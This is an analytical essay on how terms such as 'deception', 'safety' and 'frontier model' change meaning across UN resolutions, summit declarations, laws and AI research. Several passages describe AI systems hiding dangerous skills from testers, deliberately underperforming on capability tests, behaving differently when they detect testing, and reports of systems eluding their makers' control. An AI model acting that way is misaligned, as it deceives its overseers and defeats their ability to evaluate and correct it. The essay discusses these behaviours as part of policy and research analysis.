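# How technical AI safety terms change meaning in intergovernmental texts

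## What the texts are and how a change of meaning is identified

Since 2023, governments, United Nations bodies and AI companies have issued many texts about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including resolutions, summit declarations, voluntary pledges and laws. The drafters took much of their vocabulary from AI researchers and security testers, including "frontier models", "red-teaming", "deception" and "loss of control", but did not always keep the original meanings.

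Deception is an example of a term whose meaning changed. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration, published by the UK government, notes risks from the capability to "generate deceptive content", which most readers will take to mean material such as faked videos and cloned voices. In July 2026, a scientific panel created by the UN General Assembly defined deception in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) as an AI system systematically misleading people or other agents about "its knowledge, plans or capabilities". On the face of it, this definition excludes a faked video of a minister, which the Bletchley wording covers. It does cover a model that hides a dangerous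 skill from its testers, though it would be a stretch to read the Bletchley wording that way.

How much such a difference matters depends partly on the kind of text in which each wording stands.

### Kinds of text and how far each binds

Treaties legally bind the states that ratify them, and statutes bind the people and companies within the jurisdiction of the legislature that passed them. Most of the other texts are soft law, meaning written commitments that states or companies accept without being legally obliged to keep them. Soft law takes several forms, which vary in how strongly they commit those who accept them.

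The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote, acts through resolutions. These are mostly recommendations to states, but they have more force within the UN itself. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for students who simulate its debates, compares them to the "law" of the Organization. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created the scientific panel and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Indian outlet Onmanorama (2026) describes it as the product of intergovernmental negotiations. The resolution did not require any company to test or report anything.

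A summit declaration represents the position of its signatories only, and their number varies considerably. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' text, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). People from over 100 countries attended the next summit, in Paris, which adopted the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed it, not including the United States or the United Kingdom.

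Even a declaration's name can vary by publisher. A text of 9 November 2026 is a call in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and both in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The difference in name has no legal effect. US government lawyers wrote in *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character* that whether a document creates obligations depends on the parties' intent, as reflected in its language, regardless of its title.

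Company commitments are a separate kind of text. At Seoul, 16 companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are promises about how they would assess and limit the dangers of their strongest models. No state is a party to them. By contrast, both heads of government and chief executives signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, still thought the call lacked enforcement power.

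National strategies, such as the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, mostly tell a government's own departments what to pursue, and outsiders can rarely enforce them. Agencies must follow an executive order, but it may leave companies just as free as a strategy does. Under US Executive Order 14409, for example, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A provision in a statute can be binding law and still require nothing for the moment. Tanner and colleagues note, for instance, that the EU deferred the high-risk obligations of its AI Act by 16 months.

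| Date | Text | Parties | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Political declaration, not binding |
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | UN member states, by consensus | Recommendation |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | Political declaration, not binding |
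| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at launch | Voluntary promises |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Political declaration, not binding |
| 13 June 2024 | EU AI Act | EU legislature; covers those who supply or use AI in the EU | Binding statute, applicable in stages |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open to member states and others | Treaty, binding on those that ratify |
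| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN member states | Political commitments annexed to a resolution |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | 58 countries; not the US or UK | Political declaration, not binding |
| 10 July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that choose to sign | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | UN member states | Creates UN bodies; no duties for companies |
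| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | State legislature; covers developers of the largest models | Binding state statute |
| 2 June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | US president | Binds federal agencies; voluntary for developers |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch government's list; early press reports had six and ten | Political declaration, not binding |

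The scientific panel's report is expert advice that no state negotiated, so it does not belong among these texts. The United Nations (2026) stressed at the launch that the report's 40 authors serve in a personal capacity. They declare broad agreement with the findings, but no member has to endorse every point, and they state that the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because these would politicise the evidence. States would have to argue about the panel's definition of deception only if a delegation proposed it for a resolution. If they accepted it, it could become agreed language, which is wording that negotiators reuse from an earlier text to avoid reopening the dispute.

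### Preambles, operative paragraphs and verbs

Grammatically, a UN resolution is one long sentence. It begins with the name of the organ, followed by a preamble and an operative part. According to the United Nations' *Editorial Manual*, the preamble sets out the considerations behind the text, and the operative part states the organ's opinion or the action it wants. Preambular paragraphs open with words like "Recalling" or "Noting" and have no numbers. An operative paragraph opens with a present-tense verb such as "Decides", "Urges" or "Requests" and, under the United Nations' drafting rules, has a number unless it is the only one.

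It matters where in a text a technical term appears. *Drafting Resolutions* teaches students that some imprecision is tolerable in a preamble, but that operative paragraphs should be precise because somebody has to implement them. If "human oversight" appears only in the preamble, negotiators may never have argued about what it means.

Operative verbs also differ in the political pressure they convey. According to the same guide, "requests" is the most common and most neutral, "calls upon" is stronger, "urges" is stronger still, and "demands", which is rare, is the strongest. Even "demands" does not make a General Assembly recommendation legally binding.

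"Notes" ranks very low on that scale. In *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001), a text of a few lines, the UN General Assembly reiterated that both are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The Assembly's record of the decision dates its adoption to 7 September 2001.

Summit declarations follow no such manual, though diplomats use much the same verbs in them. At Bletchley the governments "note" the potential for risks from deceptive content. They "encourage" all relevant actors to be transparent about their plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities, which those actors may ignore. They commit themselves, though rather gently, when they "resolve" to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Their "note" is not quite as neutral as the Assembly's, because in the next sentence they affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing everything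 they have just listed. At Seoul, six months later, the leaders use the verb more neutrally. They "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" but do not endorse them. Endorsement would probably have made it harder to treat the content of those commitments as the companies' own affair.

Drafters use different words when they intend a text to be legally binding. The United States told the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for texts that create legal rights or obligations. The slides *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024), by a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry, list "parties", "obligations" and "shall" as treaty terms, and "participants", "commitments" and "will" as their equivalents in non-binding instruments.

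Drafters sometimes break these habits, so the verb is good evidence of how firmly they wanted to commit, but it can still mislead. The signatories of the Paris Call "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations". "Agree" is the treaty verb, but the text has no provision for ratification or entry into force, so anyone who judges by intent will find it hard to read this as a treaty promise.

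### Four questions for comparing two wordings

Drift is a change, from one text to another, in what a term refers to, who it applies to or how its presence is established. A reader can identify drift by asking four questions of each text: who or what acts, what the term applies to, how one would establish that what it refers to is present, and who has what obligations because of it.

In the Bletchley declaration, the governments mention a capability to generate deceptive content but don't say who is deceiving. Since they worry elsewhere in the declaration about AI amplifying disinformation, the natural reading is that a person deceives, using AI as a tool. In the panel's definition, the system itself does the misleading. The panel's members do mention people when they write that a model might underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities because humans told it to, or by its own choice.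 Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report rests on a definition of AI that avoids mentioning the humans responsible. His objection is to the definition of AI, but it also applies to deception, because a definition in which only a machine acts gives a regulator no person to address.

The two wordings also apply to different things. Deceptive content is an artefact, such as a picture, a recording or an article, and can be about anything, while the panel uses "deception" for conduct that has to concern the system itself. The panel also warns of "content designed to mislead" in its summary, but does not classify it as deception.

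The gap is widest in the evidence required. An investigator needs only one video, which can be compared with what actually happened. Showing that a system misleads people "systematically" requires repeated trials and an independent way to find out what information the system had. The panel describes two obstacles. First, models may recognise that they are being tested and behave accordingly. Second, although researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal activations to estimate whether it is being honest, outside evaluators would need deeper access than they have now to check such a tool on a closed model.

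Neither text places a duty on anyone. The Bletchley governments called for the risk to be addressed without saying by whom, and the panel has no power to impose anything. The wordings would still lead legislators towards different laws. A legislator acting on the Bletchley concern would probably consider labels for AI-made material or penalties for those who spread fakes. The panel's concern leads towards requiring developers to test their models and let outsiders examine them.

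The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 already listed "manipulation and deception" among the ways a model might evade human oversight, two years before the panel reported. There is also little reason to think that the panel took the word from Bletchley. Bletchley and the panel's report therefore should not be treated as a before and an after. A claim of drift in the strict sense requires evidence that the term passed from one text to the other, such as a cross-reference. Such evidence often exists. The leaders at Seoul described their declaration as building on Bletchley, and the Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments. Where there is no such evidence, two communities may simply have used the same word for different things.

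### Why a shared word can mean different things

Scholars have explained such differences in several ways without treating them as mistakes. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in a 1989 article on the early years of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. Professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators all contributed to the museum, for different reasons. Star and Griesemer argued that these groups could cooperate because they shared objects loose enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing. Maps of California were one such object. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed shaded ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state. "Human oversight" may work in a similar way, as a term that a laboratory and a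 ministry both recognise but use differently.

In a 2004 article on Southeast Asia, Amitav Acharya described norm localisation, in which local actors rework a foreign norm until it fits their existing beliefs and practices, and tend to resist what they cannot make fit. His cases came from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose members adapted the European idea of common security into a regional forum that suited their habits of consultation. They resisted proposals that would have loosened their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. If Acharya is right, one should expect a government to incorporate an imported AI term into law it already administers, and to narrow the term to fit that law.

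Constructive ambiguity is more deliberate. Diplomats use the phrase, which they usually credit to Henry Kissinger, for wording that each side can read in its own way, so that they can sign now and leave the disagreement for later. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the American side "acknowledges" the view of Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait that there is one China, without saying outright that it shares that view. An everyday version occurs at the UN. *Drafting Resolutions* tells its students that every draft now goes through informal consultations, that delegations give up language for the sake of compromise, and that the final text may be unclear through no fault of the drafter. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Bletchley Declaration looks like a possible example of constructive ambiguity, since it let China and the United States sign the same sentence and decide separately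 what was appropriate.

Readers can rarely tell from the published wording alone which explanation is right. A vague phrase may be a compromise reached after hard negotiation, or wording that nobody thought about. Earlier drafts or the negotiators' recollections are better evidence.

Researchers often had no settled meaning for diplomats to depart from, which is a serious objection to the word "drift". For example, *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. In *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, the false beliefs have to benefit the system. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception*, a brief for the Secretary-General, is closer to the panel's definition. It says a system deceives when it misleads others about what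 it knows, intends or can do, and it excludes ordinary mistakes and hallucinations.

The definitions cover different cases. A company might, for example, tune a chatbot to sell a product by making false claims about it. Park and colleagues' definition plausibly covers this. Whether the 2025 wording does depends on whether the chatbot benefits or only the company does. Under the advisory board's and the panel's definitions, it is probably not deception, because the false claims are about the product and not the chatbot. Even "artificial intelligence" has no fixed meaning to start from. The panel calls it a "moving target", a term that has shifted from symbolic AI through machine learning to generative and agentic AI.

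The objection is a good one, and we should not rely much on the metaphor. The four questions do not depend on it, because they require no original meaning. We ask them of each text separately and compare the answers, giving a research paper no more authority than a resolution. If researchers already disagree about who has to benefit from a falsehood, we can ask which of them, if any, a later declaration follows. A difference in the answers does not necessarily mean that someone has made a mistake, because technical usage is sometimes too narrow for public purposes. For example, a definition limited to what a system conceals about itself is of little use to the minister in the faked video.

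## Safety: from preventing harmful failures to a list of public goals

AI researchers usually call a system safe if it does not cause serious harm through failure, misuse or misalignment. A failure is a malfunction, such as an X-ray model missing tumours on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Misuse occurs when a person uses a system to cause harm intentionally, for instance by getting a chatbot to help make a toxin. A misaligned system pursues aims that differ from what its developers or users intend.

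This technical meaning is fairly recent and has already widened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, was about accidents, defined as unintended harm from poor design. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace much of the field's technical agenda to that paper's five problems: avoiding side effects, preventing a system from gaming the measure of its success, supervising work that people cannot check in full, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. Amodei and colleagues mentioned misuse, security and fairness only as neighbouring topics. The definition has since come to include misuse, while security and fairness are mostly treated as separate fields.

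In older branches of engineering, the difference between safety and security is whether there is an adversary. At a nuclear plant, a pump failure is a safety problem and sabotage is a security problem. Many researchers apply this distinction to AI, using "security" to mean protecting a model from people who want to steal it, tamper with its training data or trick it into ignoring its instructions. Misuse is hard to classify this way. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a toxin is an adversary, but the people at risk are third parties, and the model may be working as its developers built it. Laboratories and governments treat such cases sometimes as safety and sometimes as security, and this inconsistency became important when governments renamed their safety institutes.

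The line between safety and ethics depends largely on what people think has gone wrong. Suppose that a recruitment model ranks women below equally qualified men because past employers did. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to diagnose a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a system reproducing historical inequality and ask whose interests the objective served. In practice the two overlap. For example, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by about 100 experts at the request of governments, classes bias as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and loss of control.

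### What counts as "safe, secure and trustworthy"

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly gave the word a much wider meaning in the sixth preambular paragraph of resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, traces the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. This is therefore drift in the strict sense, because the route from one text to the other is known. Biden's order required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. The resolution, which the United States led and more than 120 states co-sponsored, set goals and principles but no rules. The order was already broad, since it also dealt with privacy, civil rights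 and competition, but the Assembly went further and wrote aims of this kind into a definition.

The definition applies "for the purpose of this resolution" and covers systems "in the non-military domain". It lists eleven stages in a system's life, from pre-design to decommissioning, and then nine qualities. All three adjectives share this definition, so it does not distinguish a safe system from a secure one. None of the nine qualities is specifically about avoiding accidents or attacks.

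The human rights group ARTICLE 19 criticised the resolution's limit to non-military systems in *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*. It argued that blanket military exemptions are inconsistent with international law, and that words like "safe" should apply to military systems at least as much as to civilian ones. It also pointed out that no standard exists for telling the two apart when a system has both uses. That objection is hard to answer for general-purpose models, because a hospital and an army can license the same one.

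The stages include sale and procurement, which organisations carry out. A ministry's purchasing rules could therefore affect whether a system counts as "safe", even though another ministry might buy the same model under different rules. The wording is ambiguous, however, because the nine qualities could describe either the systems or the stages of their life cycle.

Some of the qualities are properties a tester could look for in a system, while others describe what people want from AI or how people should behave.

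| Quality | Could a tester establish it from the system? | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Yes, for a stated task | Error rates over repeated trials, including unfamiliar inputs |
| Privacy preserving | Mostly | Attempts to extract personal data from the model, plus an audit of how its operator handles data |
| Explainable | In part | Whether the explanations match what drives the output; there is no agreed level of explanation that is enough |
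| Inclusive | In part | Performance across languages, accents and disabilities; who took part in the design is not visible in the system |
| Respecting human rights and international law | In part | Tests for discrimination; otherwise a legal judgement about a particular use |
| Human-centric | No | A view of whose interests come first |
| Ethical | No | An ethical standard, which the Assembly did not supply |
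| Sustainable development oriented | No | What people use the system for |
| Responsible | No | The conduct of developers and operators |

"Sustainable development oriented" is the term that is most clearly a policy aim. The same forecasting model can help farmers plan irrigation or help a company find oil, and no test of the model would show how it will be used. Reliability is closest to the technical meaning of safety, but safety researchers would not accept it as a substitute, because a model that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent every time is highly reliable but unsafe.

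The resolution still mentions failure and misuse, but as risks outside the definition. In the next paragraph of the preamble, the Assembly recognises risks from "improper or malicious" design and use of AI. Most of the listed risks concern matters such as digital divides, discrimination and privacy, but the list ends with accidents and threats from malicious actors. Misalignment is harder to find. One could perhaps call a misaligned system improperly designed, but probably few delegates had this in mind. The American representative did speak of "many existential challenges" when introducing the draft, according to the United Nations' summary of the meeting.

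### What the definition does to paragraphs 2 and 5

The definition in the preamble affects the meaning of operative paragraphs that use the defined term. In paragraph 2, which uses it twice, the Assembly resolves to promote safe, secure and trustworthy systems in order to speed up progress on the UN's sustainable development goals. Replacing the term with its definition makes the sentence partly circular, because states are then promoting systems oriented towards sustainable development to achieve sustainable development.

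The Assembly also stresses that the standard for such systems should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access to their benefits". A technical safety standard does sometimes hinder these, because part of its purpose is to keep a dangerous system off the market until it is fixed. Paragraph 2 does not oblige developers to do anything, but a state that objected to such a delay could cite it to argue that the delay was contrary to the standard. The argument would have some merit, since the countries that wait longest for new technology often have the least say over the rules.

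Paragraph 5 is closer to a prohibition. The Assembly calls upon states, and other stakeholders "where applicable", to stop using systems if nobody can operate them without breaching international human rights law, or if they pose "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of those rights. "Calls upon" is firmer than "encourages", the verb used in paragraph 6, where the Assembly lists measures such as testing before deployment.

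The drafters used "artificial intelligence systems" in this call instead of the defined term. The non-military limit is part of the definition, so on a literal reading it does not apply to paragraph 5, and the call to stop would cover military systems that breach human rights law. The American Society of International Law's note treats the whole resolution as limited to the non-military domain, and a state with a military AI programme would surely insist on that. A group like ARTICLE 19 could still argue for the literal reading.

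Paragraph 5 sets a legal test. A model could show dangerous capabilities in every laboratory test and still fall outside the paragraph, unless someone demonstrated that its use put human rights at undue risk. This could be demonstrated for a model that helps people make weapons, since it threatens the right to life. But the paragraph's call concerns use, so it would be hard to apply to a developer that has trained such a model but not yet deployed it.

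### Safety institutes without "safety"

Within fifteen months of the resolution, the British and American governments had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

Britain's institute dates from the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Its original aim, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the name should reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and announced that the institute would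 not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. These statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much about bias, whatever its original aims were.

Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them. His use of "security" therefore still covered misalignment, although engineers normally use the word for protection against adversaries.

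The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the agency had dropped its focus on bias. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* addressed the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which AI Now saw as a turn towards frontier AI in defence and national security. The General Assembly had left defence out of its definition.

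On 3 June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre still does some of the work one would expect of a safety institute, including making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

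These evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2025 that probably left out most misalignment, which researchers had seen mainly in experiments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) mentions reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, which weaken the case for leaving misalignment out. The task list includes covert, malicious behaviour, but only in the systems of "adversaries". Other tasks have little to do with safety in any sense. The centre is to assess the state of international AI competition, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

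Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name. Both are partly right, because model testing continued, but competition with other countries became a much larger part of the reason for it.

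The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the US Department of Commerce considers a better term for the technology's promise. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but under the order "super intelligence" means AI of any kind. The centre's parent institute, NIST, lists the centre's tasks on its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

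The centre's capacity and independence are more in doubt than its written mandate. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were to give the White House informal reports.

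The international network of safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in 2024, with a mission statement that included the aim to "advance AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) describes a resulting emphasis on developing testing and evaluation methods. The members have continued this work, meeting in Seoul to work on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International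 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

The network's new name refers to a method but not its purpose. One can measure a model's skill at selling insurance as well as at designing pathogens. Leaving the purpose open probably makes cooperation easier among governments that disagree about what safety is, but it also lets members take part without accepting any particular view of which hazards matter.

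### Whether the wide meaning is a loss

Critics of the General Assembly's definition say that it leaves out the hazards researchers coined the term for. A system can do well on the list without anyone having looked for those hazards. For example, a crop-forecasting service that is accurate, explains its forecasts, protects farmers' data and works in Swahili has most of the nine qualities, even if the general-purpose model it runs on would help someone grow a pathogen. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, the "scoping argument", according to which calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for engineers to build into a model.

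Defenders of a wide meaning reply that the narrow one was never neutral. One of their objections, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that marginalised communities already suffer. In *Wired* in 2022, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, connected the prevailing narrow idea of AI safety with effective altruism, a movement that had rich backers in the technology industry. The original network of institutes gives some support to the worry that a small group set the agenda, since Kenya was its only African member and it had no members from Latin America.

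Developing countries had practical reasons to prefer the wide meaning. Brazil, Kenya and Zambia were among the sponsors of the draft resolution, whose preamble refers to the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in keeping pace with AI. A country with no frontier laboratory can do little about misalignment, but it can press for systems that work in its languages and for access that does not depend on wealth. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which China sponsored and the United States supported.

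The Biden administration treated the two meanings as compatible. Kamala Harris, then vice president, welcomed resolution 78/265 with a call to address "the full spectrum of risk", from bias to catastrophes affecting all humanity.

Roytburg and Miller used coauthorship to estimate how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, covering 2020 to 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 matched safety terms only, 2,959 matched ethics terms only, and 609, or 9.5%, matched both.

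The co-author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. A chain of at most five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random across the same network.

These numbers are good evidence that the two groups tend to publish separately, but Roytburg and Miller's claim of a deep split is less convincing. They classed 51% of the authors in the network as "mixed", meaning that their papers matched both keyword lists. They also stress the network's reliance on a few go-betweens, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration seems to come from the general shape of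 the network rather than a divide between safety and ethics. They also measured only co-authorship, so a safety researcher who reads and cites the ethics literature but never writes with its authors counts as separate from it.

The study makes the story about a few laboratories look incomplete, since 9,634 authors in the sample had published only on the safety side. A small group could still have set the agenda those authors follow, and the study cannot settle which meaning of safety is better. Roytburg and Miller believe that the split has carried over into policy. They complain that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risks. The first criticism is a little harsh on the International AI Safety Report, which has a section on bias.

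The breadth of the Assembly's list is defensible, because a state can reasonably want AI that is inclusive and also unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. The single definition for "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" is harder to defend. If a system fails on one of the nine qualities, a regulator relying on the resolution cannot tell whether it is unsafe, insecure or merely untrustworthy, and these problems call for different remedies. The International AI Safety Report lists bias and loss of control separately under malfunctions, so a government using its categories can care about both risks and still identify which one a particular system poses.

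## Frontier model: from dangerous capability to computing power and market position

"Frontier" usually determines which models and companies a rule or promise covers, whereas "safe" mostly describes what governments want from AI. In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. That definition is too imprecise for a rule, so since 2023 drafters have tried to define the term by what a model can do, how much computing power was used to train it, or who built it.

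### A definition with the danger built in

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that governments should regulate a small class of models before they caused harm. Its 24 authors came mostly from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation, mounting unprecedented cyber-attacks and evading human control.

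The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they proposed have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think any model then in use had such capabilities, so under their definition the frontier probably began with the next generation of models. They left out narrow models, such as a drug-discovery system that had proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules in an experiment, because they thought more targeted rules would suit these better.

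Researchers had not settled on this usage. Two months earlier, Toby Shevlane and colleagues had defined frontier models as those that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. This definition, which Anderljung and colleagues quote in a footnote, did not require a model to be dangerous. Diplomats therefore had at least two research meanings to choose from.

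At Bletchley in November 2023, governments chose a definition closer to Shevlane's. The declaration published by the UK government defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". OpenAI's GPT-4 was now the obvious example, though Anderljung and colleagues would probably have left it out. The governments also included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", which Anderljung and colleagues had excluded.

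Harm is therefore still part of the test for narrow systems, but not for general-purpose ones. For these, the governments instead make a separate claim that "particular safety risks arise" at the frontier. This is arguably an improvement, because evidence could show the Bletchley claim to be false. If frontier models are dangerous by definition, no evidence can count against the statement that they are dangerous.

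The declaration's wording had come through industry and the host government. In July 2023 an association of leading AI companies had defined frontier models as large models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, and a British discussion paper for the summit used almost the same words as the declaration. In the chair's statement, the UK government called the result an "initial mutual understanding of frontier AI", which suggests it expected the understanding to change.

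### A line that moves with every release

"Today's" can mean two things in the Bletchley definition. If it means November 2023, the definition sets a fixed threshold at about the level of GPT-4, and three years later many models meet it, including some that anyone can download. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the threshold rises with each new leading model. The second reading is more natural for a term like "frontier". The definition in the commitments that companies made at Seoul in May 2024 refers only to "the most advanced models", without "today's", which favours the second reading even more.

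The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one capabilities index, which can be used to track how fast the threshold for a frontier model rises. The top score has gone up by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini set the record for reasoning models on 12 September 2024 with a score of 136.6. Its successor o1 scored 142.7 on 17 December, so if only the record holder counts as a frontier model, o1-mini was one for 96 days.

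"Match" is also hard to apply. The Bletchley governments did not specify how close a model has to come or which capabilities to compare. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on the index in March 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 142.6 to 147.3. That overlaps with o1's interval of 140.9 to 143.7, so we cannot tell from the index whether o1 still matched the leading model.

This affects which models a promise about frontier AI covers. The Bletchley governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. Suppose that a company's model can help a novice make a pathogen, and that a rival overtakes it after three months. The model leaves the category, though it is as dangerous as before and probably has more users. If the promise was to test before release, this matters little, because the company has already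 done the testing. The gap is larger for a company that always releases its models six months behind the leader, because it never has a frontier model, even if each of its models equals one that was at the frontier six months earlier.

The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 tried to avoid the uncertainty by naming specific models. Their commitments covered models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, and they gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The examples made the threshold clear but soon became outdated.

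There is a good reason to want a moving line, though, because nobody has experience with a model that surpasses all earlier ones, while testers and users gradually learn what an older model does. Anderljung and colleagues considered a version based on this reasoning, in which a regulator would cover only models likely to surpass the most capable ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. The line would then move when evidence came in and not merely when a competitor released a new model. They acknowledged that it is difficult to predict which planned models will surpass the known ones. A new model may use less computing power than an old one and still be more capable because it has a better algorithm or better data.

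### Three laws that count operations

Developers need to know before training starts whether a rule will apply to them. The amount of computation is one of the few things they can estimate by then. The unit is a single arithmetic operation, usually a multiplication or addition of two numbers, and a common approximation for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

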